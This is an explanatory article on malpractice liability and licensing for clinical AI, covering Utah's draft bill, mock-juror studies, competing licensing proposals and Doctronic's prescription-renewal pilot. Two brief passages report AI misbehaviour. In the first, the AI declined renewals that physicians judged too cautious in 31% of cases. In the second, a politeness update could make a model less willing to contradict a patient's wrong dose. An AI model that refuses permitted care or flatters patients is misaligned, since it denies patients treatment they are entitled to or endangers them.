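If a message service showed its reviewers only the flagged answers, the unflagged answers would fail this test. Under the draft, a system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review could operate in Utah only under a special agreement with the state.

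The last item on the list will be the hardest to enforce. A reviewer might manage 160 routine renewals in a day but not 160 messages that each require a search through a long medical record. Time stamps would expose the worst cases, such as a doctor who approved 900 answers in an eight-hour shift, an average of 32 seconds each.

But the definition covers the conditions of review, not its results. Biro's physicians each had only 18 drafts to review and full authority to rewrite them, yet they missed most of the errors. A hospital could measure each reviewer's performance directly by inserting known errors into their queue, as airports do with security screeners.

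The draft also offers the reviewer some protection. When a clinician relies on a mistaken output, the court would presume that she met the standard of care, unless something the system showed her could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could rebut the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

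Some cases would be easy to decide. A doctor who approves daily methotrexate for arthritis should lose the presumption, because a competent doctor knows that the dose is weekly. The presumption should hold in a case that worries the AMA, where a plausible recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results and the physician may have no way to check what went into the system.

The difficult cases are errors that most doctors would miss but perhaps should not. In Biro's study, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. A doctor's lawyer could cite that result to argue that an overlooked blood clot was not reasonably detectable. The patient's lawyer would reply that any doctor should recognise the signs, no matter how many colleagues had grown careless. If courts accepted the doctor's argument, doctors' trust in AI would gradually lower the standard of care.

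### How jurors treat a doctor who overrules the AI

There are few real verdicts to go by. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues therefore used mock jurors. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or a growth in the lung, and varied what the jurors learned about AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

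*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 652 people read a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When the story involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed, although the radiologist made the same mistake each time. In a lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer.

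Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist a good deal. When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, only 48.8% sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI is magic and gets everything right. Arguably, the jurors then became too lenient, because the other half of the flags were real bleeds, and a radiologist needs a strong reason to dismiss a warning that is right half the time.

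In a second study, published in March 2026, the same group tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants, acting as jurors, read that an AI had flagged a brain scan and that the radiologist had wrongly found no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag, and in the other, both before and after. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk*, 106 of 142 jurors (about 75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, and 74 of 140 (53%) did after two.

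Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer. A service that sends a million answers a day would need well over 6,250 reviewers if they had to read each patient's message before seeing the draft.

These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the participants read a short account, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Still, the results suggest that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists who disagree and are wrong will find it used against them. They may order an unnecessary scan instead, leaving the patient with the worry and some of the cost.

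Utah's presumption could strengthen that incentive. It covers a clinician who follows a wrong output, but one who overrides a correct output has only a general assurance that not using AI is not in itself negligent. Yet hospitals employ reviewers to overrule the AI when it is wrong. The legislature could correct the imbalance by extending the presumption to clinicians who record a sound reason for disagreeing with the AI.

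### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins describe something similar in medicine. Bettelheim quotes them arguing that people see the operator as in control of the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They note that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

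If a doctor approves 900 of an AI's answers in a shift and one of them mistakenly prescribes daily methotrexate, her name is on the prescription. The names of the manager who set her quota and the developer who trained that version of the AI are not. Copying the AI makes this worse, because the same fault can reach thousands of reviewers in one day. Each reviewer who misses it will look like a separate careless doctor, and a board that handles the complaints one at a time may not notice that they all come from the same fault.

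Supporters of human review can reply that the law can base liability on the authority and time a person actually had. A doctor who had the patient's full record, ten minutes and the power to reject the prescription should answer for approving it, but if the hospital gave her only 32 seconds, the hospital should answer. The AMA's policy takes a step in this direction with its rule for hospitals that require a product. Utah's draft goes further. It would stop hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment, and would expose those who control a system that acts before review to malpractice suits.

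This is fairer to the reviewer, but it loses some of the simplicity of relying on her signature. The patient's lawyer now has to find out who set the quota, what the screen showed and whether anyone had complained about the workload, and the hospital holds most of those records. A medical board is more limited because it only has power over the doctor's licence. It can send her on a course about AI errors, but the AI version that wrote "daily" will keep drafting the same prescription for whoever takes over her queue.

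## Licensing an AI system to practise

If a state licensed the AI itself, the state's medical board could test each version before patients relied on it, limit the drugs it may prescribe and withdraw permission from every copy in the state. A licence could also let the AI treat some patients without a doctor's signature. Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania told Penn LDI that AI which only assists clinicians is limited by the number of clinicians. Bergman argues that AI systems would have to handle some care with little or no supervision to close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians.

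The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews medical AI as a device. It has cleared over 1,000 AI tools, according to Medical Dialogues, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. That process is poorly suited to a general medical assistant. One company may have trained the model, a second fine-tuned it and a third supplied a plug-in. Penn LDI points out that nobody is then clearly accountable for the whole product. The product also keeps changing after the FDA has reviewed it.

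### From examination to renewal

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed a licence for AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel added more exact requirements in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Both plans follow the stages of a doctor's career.

Suppose a developer wants its model to provide primary care at a rural clinic that has lost its last physician. Under the plan that Bergman described to Penn LDI, the model must first take all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and any relevant specialty examinations, and score at least as high as the median recent human candidate. This is stricter than the requirement for doctors, who only have to pass.

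The model then works at the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does in residency, while human clinicians review its cases. If it performs well enough over a set number of patients, it receives a licence for a defined scope of practice in that setting. The model might take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe. It would refer any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope to a human. The licence would expire after a year or two unless the licensing office renewed it.

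Bressman and colleagues would write new "national board examinations" for AI, with a separate test for each competence, such as reading images. Accredited health systems would run the supervised trial. According to Penn LDI, each hospital's AI committee would then decide what the system may do there within the licensed scope, and could switch it off if its results fell below a threshold. Bergman also wants hospitals to test every system on their own patients. One reason is that hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, that a vendor's good results may not hold for their patients.

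### Model, setting, company or function

The proposals differ most on what would hold the licence. According to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, Bressman and colleagues' plan would give a developer a licence for its base model. One licence could then cover every hospital that uses the model, with local committees checking each deployment. Bergman's licence covers a model in a particular setting, which is closer to what the patient encounters. Bergman objected to a White House order on frontier models because "the review process itself sits at the wrong level", since the clinical risk depends on the deployment.

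The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would license companies that deliver healthcare through AI. Its model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would make such a "corporate or legal entity" a new type of healthcare provider. The institute posted version 2.1 of the bill on 25 September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

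In the AMA's framework of 13 October 2026, "licensure" means permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine", according to a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the framework as covering which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable.

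| Proposal | What holds the licence | Who grants it | Pass mark | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The base model | Ideally a new federal digital licensing board | A minimum score for each competence | The developer reruns updated tests every year |
| Bergman and colleagues | A model in a particular setting | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department | The median human score on licensing examinations, then a supervised trial | One or two years |
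| Cicero Institute | A company | The director of a state licensing division | The performance of a reasonably prudent human provider | Normally two years provisional, then a full licence with annual reports |
| AMA | An AI system, for one defined function | Not settled | Evidence that it performs the function well | As long as its performance holds up |

The AMA's distinction matters in cases that nobody planned for, even though permission to do otherwise forbidden medical work is effectively a licence. If a state authorised an AI to renew existing prescriptions, the AI could not change a dose without separate authorisation. Cicero's act starts from the opposite presumption, treating AI services within its scope as authorised unless officials identify a specific safety risk and have data to support it.

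Under Cicero's act, whether an AI needs a licence depends on how independently it works and how ill the patient is. An AI that explains what methotrexate does is exempt, as is one that suggests options to a patient with a stable chronic illness. An AI that renews the patient's prescription under a doctor's supervision needs a licence, and one that renews it alone needs a licence for full autonomy. An AI that advises on an emergency needs a licence if people would rely on its advice in place of a clinician's judgement.

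An exempt advice service for minor complaints could still receive a message like the one in Biro's study, in which a child's apparent stomach bug was a diabetic emergency. The act classifies a condition by the information reasonably available at the time, so the AI's own first assessment could influence whether the case seemed to need a licensed provider.

### Cicero's 90-day deadline

Version 2.0 of Cicero's act, from August, gives the director 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide. A full ethics review can add 30 more. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once its responsible official swears that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first.

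The Cicero Institute wants to prevent officials from blocking an application by ignoring it. That concern is reasonable when Pennsylvania's medical board, for example, opens more cases than it closes. But a decision can also be late because the evidence is hard to judge. With an automatic licence based on the company's own sworn statement, a service that sends a million answers a day would send 90 million before the licence expired.

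During the provisional period, the director may cap the number of patients, limit the company to certain counties or have physicians review the first cases. A large exception to the limits on numbers and places lets patients use the service with a physician's referral and their own consent if they have a life-threatening illness, live in an area short of health workers or cannot see a suitable clinician in time. These patients may have the most to gain from a new service, but they could include some of the sickest people in the state, and they would be using it before it had met the human benchmark.

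### What happened to the bills

Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions of Cicero's act in 2026, but neither bill passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators and companies together to write model bills, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* with much the same wording as Cicero's for its members to debate. Penn LDI (2026) reported in May that at least 47 states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI, on subjects that also include bias audits, payment and patient consent.

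The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the FDA had approved or cleared the system and the state allowed it to prescribe. The bill was still pending in 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would not create an examination or a supervised trial, so a state that wanted either would have to add its own.

Doctors have mostly resisted the idea of an AI practitioner. A resolution proposed within the AMA in March, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The Federation advises the boards that grant licences but grants none itself. In June, the AMA's delegates took a softer line and voted to study licensing, according to Awesome Capital (2026). But they also insisted that medicine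 stay under physicians' oversight, and in November the AMA announced a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

The AMA's October framework leaves AI companies able to seek permission for particular tasks, provided they do not call the AI a doctor. The AMA's existing policy is stricter about supervision. With few exceptions, it calls for a physician who could provide the same service without AI to be able to intervene in medical decisions. An AI working alone at a clinic with no physician would need one of those exceptions.

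### What an examination can show

Language models were already answering USMLE-style questions well enough to pass in 2023, so Bergman's first requirement would probably exclude few leading models today. The licensing office would also have trouble working out a median, because the examiners have reported Step 1 only as pass or fail since 2022 and the office would need their underlying scores.

A bigger problem is that an examination tests ability under set conditions. A typical question describes the patient clearly, includes the relevant test results and offers a list of answers. But a patient writing to a clinic at night may leave out the most important symptom, and a good doctor has to notice what is missing and ask about it. The examination also tests the model without the clinic's instructions, records and software, any of which could make a sound model dangerous to use.

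Even under examination conditions, one sitting can be misleading. Two models might each score 97% on a medical examination, but one always fails the same 3% of questions, all about drug doses for children, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt. If the examiners ask every question five times and require five right answers, the first model still scores 97%, but the second scores about 86% (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). A board could license the first model for adults only, but no limit on scope would make the second safe, because it might get any patient's dose wrong.

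Real models presumably have both kinds of fault, and a board could not tell from the score on a single sitting of an exam how much of each a model had.

Supporters of licensing point out that an AI can retake the whole examination in an afternoon, hundreds of times if necessary, while a doctor who passes the USMLE never has to take it again. Examiners could change irrelevant details, such as the patient's name or the order of the symptoms, and check that the answer stays the same. If somebody reported that an AI had prescribed methotrexate daily instead of weekly, they could add a question about it the next day. But they would have to keep writing new questions and keep them secret, because a developer who obtained the old ones could train a model to pass without making it any better at treating patients.

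### How many patients a trial needs

The supervised trial is meant to catch what the examination misses, but rare errors take many cases to find. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000, a board needs about 3,000 reviewed cases with no serious errors. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 3,000 cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 cases.

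Smaller trials can be falsely reassuring. Doctronic's pilot plan has a physician review 250 cases in each class of drug. A system that gets one case in 100 seriously wrong still has an 8% chance of completing 250 cases without a serious error.

The Virginia physicians described earlier took about a year to see 2,800 patients. An AI could handle 3,000 cases in minutes, but human review would take much longer. At three minutes a case and $80 an hour, reviewing 3,000 cases takes 150 hours and costs $12,000. If the reviewers notice only a third of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, the board needs about 9,000 cases. Reviewing those tak 450 hours and costs $36,000, which is still far less than the cost of training a doctor.

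But 3,000 cases overall may include very few of the patients most at risk. If one patient in 100 is pregnant, the trial includes about 30 pregnant patients. That is too few to reliably find an error that affects one in 20 of them, because the trial would have a 21% chance of missing it altogether. The board could require more cases from such groups or exclude them from the licence until it had enough. It would also need cases from more than one clinic, because 3,000 patients from one town may share a language, a pharmacy and a record system.

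No residency programme tests a new doctor this thoroughly. Cicero's benchmark, the performance of a reasonably prudent human provider, could arguably be enough for an AI too, since patients would be no worse off than with such a provider. A board might still require more, because a doctor with a slightly high error rate affects only their own patients, while a licensed model may treat patients across the whole state.

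### When an update makes a new practitioner

A doctor's practice usually changes gradually. She may read about a new drug and try it on suitable patients, but her practice otherwise stays much the same. A new version of an AI model may handle thousands of familiar cases differently from its first day. If its licence is based on a trial of the old version, the evidence comes from a system that no longer treats patients.

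Bressman and colleagues' yearly tests would catch some of these changes late. If a developer updated its model every month, up to eleven new versions could treat patients between examinations. Cicero's act also relies mainly on annual reports, although the director can suspend a licence if the data show that the AI's performance has declined. The act also limits each company to what its model's validated specifications and training data support, so a regulator could argue that a replacement model has no permission to practise.

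Version 2.0 of Cicero's act requires a company to keep a record of every version of its system, including the weights and instructions, for two years to show what changed. An investigator could then replay the decision in a particular case, as the methotrexate case requires. But the act exempts parts that the company cannot see, and it gives general-purpose language models as an example. A company that builds its service on another developer's model could therefore have a complete record of its own instructions but no record of the weights that produced the answer. The act also requires companies to stay insured for a year longer than patients have to sue. In a state with a two-year limit, a company would have to stay insured for three years but keep its records for only two.

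The FDA has a more developed answer for devices, the predetermined change control plan. Along with its application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change needs a new review. In July 2026, the agency cleared a device with a language model that talks to patients. In an article on the clearance, the law firm McGuireWoods lists such plans among the FDA expectations that developers should watch.

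This works well for a tool that finds tumours on scans, because the manufacturer can promise to retrain it on more scans and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours with no more false alarms. It is harder for a general medical assistant, because the developer cannot list everything that retraining might alter. An update meant to make the model more polite could also make it less willing to contradict a patient who has the dose wrong.

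A board could still adapt the idea by approving minor changes in advance, such as a new warning about methotrexate, if the company ran a fixed set of tests and filed the results. A hospital that rewrote its instructions to the system would repeat the tests locally. A new base model would need the full examination and a new trial. The board would need to classify updates by looking at the system's behaviour, because even a small change to the weights can have large effects.

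A review of the new version would also need to look beyond the average score. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new version gets 20 different ones wrong. Their scores are the same, but nurses who had learned to check the old version's weak points would now be checking the wrong answers. A useful safeguard would be to run the new version beside the licensed one for a few weeks. Both would answer every patient, but only the licensed version's answers would be sent, and reviewers would read the cases where the two disagreed. This costs much less than a new trial, though it cannot find errors that both versions make.

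### A state licence for software used everywhere

The US Constitution leaves the regulation of medical practice largely to the states, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards, quoted by LexBlog. A doctor who moves from Ohio to Indiana therefore needs Indiana's permission to practise there. An AI system could start treating patients in all fifty states on the same day. If every state's board gave the same examination to the same weights, they would learn little after the first result.

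After the Flexner Report of 1910 showed how uneven medical schools were, states kept the power to license doctors but came to rely on national bodies for training standards and examinations. Penn LDI argues that licences for AI would need a similar common standard. Bergman proposes that Congress set this standard by statute and make federal certification binding on the states, which would still control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. An executive order would not be enough, because it cannot override state law on its own.

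Cicero's act has states recognise one another's licences. A state's director must license a company that holds an unrestricted licence for a similar service in another state, usually without the provisional period. The exceptions cover companies in trouble with their regulator, companies that want a wider scope than they have at home, and states whose rules are "materially less protective of patient safety". This would spare a good company from repeating much of the process, but it also gives companies a reason to start in the state with the easiest trial. The second state's director could refuse, but would have to issue written findings backed by substantial evidence, which might concern a trial run by another state that holds the data.

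A state has more reason to recognise another state's approval of a model than its approval of a deployment. The weights are the same in both states, so an examination passed in one is good evidence in the other, but the patients, medical records and nearest emergency department may all be different. The second state could accept the examination and ask for a short local trial, as a hospital accepts a new surgeon's licence but watches the first few operations.

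A state licence also may not satisfy the federal government, so a company could pass a state's trial and still face regulation by the FDA. Utah and Doctronic treat AI prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but according to Penn LDI, the software is a device under the FDA's own guidance. Cicero's act is meant to stay within the states' authority by licensing a professional service, and it compares some AI services to tests that a laboratory designs for its own use. It also acknowledges that a state licence cannot authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits.

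Licensing cannot cover everyone who uses AI for medical advice, because a patient in a state that refuses to license an AI system can put the same question to a general chatbot or to an open-weight model at home. The Cicero Institute argues for its act on the grounds that people will use AI for their health whatever legislators do, and that a licensed service at least carries insurance and has to report serious harm. This argument is stronger for advice than for prescriptions, because a pharmacist will not fill a prescription from an unlicensed chatbot.

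### Who benefits from strict licensing

Critics of medical licensing have long said that it protects doctors as much as patients. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the medical profession used its control over licences to limit the number of doctors and keep their incomes high. An AI that renews prescriptions for $4 is a more serious competitor than another medical graduate. The AMA insists that a physician must oversee the AI, a requirement that would also guarantee physicians a share of the work.

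Cicero's act is designed to counter this. A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI companies may do would need a two-thirds vote of the advisory board (six of nine members) and written findings that it addresses a real risk in the least burdensome way. Only four members are practising clinicians, so they would need two more votes to impose such a restriction.

But the two-thirds rule also lets any four members block a safety rule. Four seats go to people with expertise in fields such as health technology and AI, who could come from the companies that want licences. The governor can dismiss any member at any time without giving a reason. Other licensing boards would lose the power to restrict doctors' use of a licensed AI service, so a medical board that noticed a pattern of bad prescriptions could not tell its doctors to stop relying on the service. Nonalgorithmic observes that the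 two-thirds rule, the cap on some damages and the insurance provisions plainly serve AI companies' economic interests.

The institute is open about wanting to attract those companies. Its summary for legislators, also titled *The AI Clinical Services Act*, promotes the act as an "Anti-California" strategy that will bring a state jobs and investment. The public has an interest in this too. The January version, *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), argued that AI companies cannot bill insurers without a licence, so they charge patients cash and exclude people who cannot pay. If a strict rule kept AI out of a rural clinic with no physician, its patients would still have no physician.

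A fair test of any restriction is whether its supporters would apply it to a human with the same record. If an AI and a nurse practitioner make equally few serious errors in prescription renewals, a rule that admits only the nurse practitioner needs another justification. It might be that the AI's errors all happen at once, or that nobody can tell when an update has changed it. The American Medical Association could then state what evidence would be enough to lift the rule, which would make it easier to tell whether the rule serves safety or protects a market.

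Licensing could also create new incumbents. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that regulating health AI throughout its life raises the cost of entry and concentrates the market. A single trial of 9,000 cases would cost about $36,000 in reviewers' time, which would not deter many companies. If a company had to repeat the trial for every monthly update, it would pay $432,000 a year for one function in one state. That would be a minor expense for a large developer, but a small one might not be able to pay it.

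## Utah's pilots: a state agreement in place of a licence

Utah has let companies use AI to handle prescriptions without licensing the AI, through regulatory mitigation agreements. Each agreement is a temporary contract under which the state stops enforcing certain rules against one company for one use. In return, the company accepts conditions and reports its results. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates these contracts. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

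Doctronic, which charges $4 for a renewal, signed the first agreement on prescriptions in October 2025 and opened its service in January 2026. The agreement lasts twelve months, and the state published the signed text as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlawful practice. It also excuses the AI from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record that the patient can see. Privacy law and the patient's right to sue still apply. Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and what patients complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of.

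Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, so the company has much less protection than a doctor who may lose a licence. The state cannot waive federal law, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, July 2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### One renewal, from the photograph to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for years, and her prescription has run out. On its website, Doctronic must first tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state. She creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the label and checks that the name is hers.

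Next, the system searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for anything more recent. If her doctor has changed the dose since the pharmacy printed that label, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

If the records match, the AI interviews her. It confirms how and why she takes the drug, and asks whether the drug is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers her to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and she can ask for a human at any point.

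An approved renewal goes to the patient's usual pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI. A pharmacist who has doubts can send it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

Most of what the AI knows about her health comes from her own answers. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, and she might feel well while that happens. The rise would show up in a blood test but not in a record of past prescriptions.

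The original list covered 192 drugs and combinations. The state says the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Methotrexate is not on it. But the last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and in May the office itself proposed requiring laboratory results for patients who take them. The office has since removed butalbital (a sedative used in headache pills) and flecainide (a treatment for irregular heartbeats).

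### Which phase the pilot has reached

Under the original plan, a physician would check the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy. Physicians would check the next 1,000 afterwards, then review 5% to 10% each month. The state later made the first phase stricter. Physicians must now check 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. Sampling would not count as meaningful review under Utah's draft bill, so Doctronic would still need an agreement of this kind in the last phase.

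According to Tanner, the pilot was still in its first phase in November 2026. The original term had ended in October, so the state had presumably extended it.

The small number of patients helps explain the slow progress. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The drug list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular medicines and women's health. If the state groups renewals by these classes and counts only completed ones, at most two of the nine could have reached 250 by the end of September.

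In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said Doctronic would become the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. Ten months later, Doctronic was still preparing renewals for a human to authorise.

### Whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name and licence of a physician who works for Doctronic. The state presents this as a safeguard, because there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", and says the licensing standards for that practitioner are unchanged.

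The signed agreement does not fit that description well, because in it the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider who merely serves as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A physician who reviews each renewal arguably does more than that, so the promise may matter little in the first phase. Later, physicians' names will appear on renewals they never read, and the Division has agreed not to discipline them for it.

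This spares those physicians from blame for decisions they did not make. But it also means nobody's licence is at risk if the AI approves something dangerous. So the patient has to rely on suing, and the state has to rely on its power to end the agreement.

Patients who win a lawsuit can collect damages only if the company or its insurer can pay. The office says that companies must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's clinical decisions or insure themselves. The signed Doctronic agreement has no such clause, and a start-up that insures itself can pay only what it has. It is also unclear whether an ordinary policy could cover one error repeated across thousands of patients.

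Doctronic's own terms of service would have made it even harder for patients to recover money. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient who renewed one prescription a month would pay $24 in six months, so her cap would be $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

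### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eight were physicians and three physician assistants. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They dated the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement. The state had actually signed it in October, so it had more than two months to consult them before the announcement.

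The letter's medical argument is that renewing a prescription is a treatment decision. Someone has to check whether the dose is still right, whether the drug now conflicts with another and whether the patient still needs it. Without that check, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said practising specialists had examined the plan before launch and prompted many changes. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and, in a footnote, criticised the members for writing the letter outside a public meeting. But they invited the board to review the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

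The reply was a good answer to a demand for immediate suspension, since no patient was yet getting a prescription on the AI's authority alone. It was a weaker answer to the board's broader concern, because the agreement is designed to reduce human review. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that this review would become episodic. Even when physicians read every AI draft, they can miss most of the errors, as Biro's study showed.

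In its May memorandum, the office considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. It acknowledged that a record can contain things a list of prescriptions does not, such as falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It set out three options:

- Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video visit.
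- Doctronic would recommend one or the other, but a patient could decline both and give a reason.
- Nothing would change.

The office chose the second. Its best argument was that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. At a busy clinic, a doctor may approve a queue of requests from patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. If the state held Doctronic to a higher standard, some patients might run out of medicine. The office cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

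The best reply to this argument is also in the memorandum, where the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, while the AI can do neither. The office added that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

The office also seems to have overstated the drawbacks of the strict option. It worried about the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider and so may have no record to retrieve. But those patients could have used the free video visit, so the strict rule would have excluded only people who had no record and also refused the visit. Doctronic, which normally charges $39 for a video visit, would have borne much of the expense.

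Bressman, who helped to propose a national licence for AI, objected in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) to a process in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance after launch. The state replies that it and its clinical reviewers have to approve each benchmark. The published benchmarks for Doctronic include measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but no passing scores. The state set clearer standards for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its decisions in the first 250 cases, with a threshold of 99% for the next 1,000.

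The board did gain some influence. It now has a working group that reviews proposals with the office. The State of Utah asked board members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals in its undated slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*. The slides also list long-term models for the state to study, including a licence like a physician's, with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor.

### What the first results can tell

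Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information about a case, a second physician reviewed it. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

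Neither figure would have met Legion's threshold. The 97% is also biased upward, because a second opinion could only turn a disagreement into an agreement. A fairer test would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second physician.

Still, doctors often disagree with one another, and according to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. In a status report about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported by then as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risks.

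Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription for clinical reasons. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the tuned system would be a new version, which physicians have not yet reviewed.

### Four disagreements in 500

Doctronic's application to the state cited a more impressive figure from a study co-written by both of the company's founders. The AI's treatment plan matched a clinician's in 99.2% of 500 telehealth visits. These were urgent-care visits, not prescription renewals, so the study is indirect evidence about the pilot, but it is still a useful example of how much a sample of 500 can show.

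A match in 99.2% of 500 visits leaves four disagreements, a rate of 0.8%. Another 500 visits might have produced one disagreement or nine, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.2% to 2%. If the true rate were 0.2%, a sample of 500 would have only about a 2% chance of containing four or more disagreements, and if it were 2%, about a 3% chance of containing four or fewer.

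In a million similar visits, that interval corresponds to between 2,000 and 20,000 disagreements. The range accounts only for chance, so the real number could fall outside it if the million patients were older or had more illnesses than the 500.

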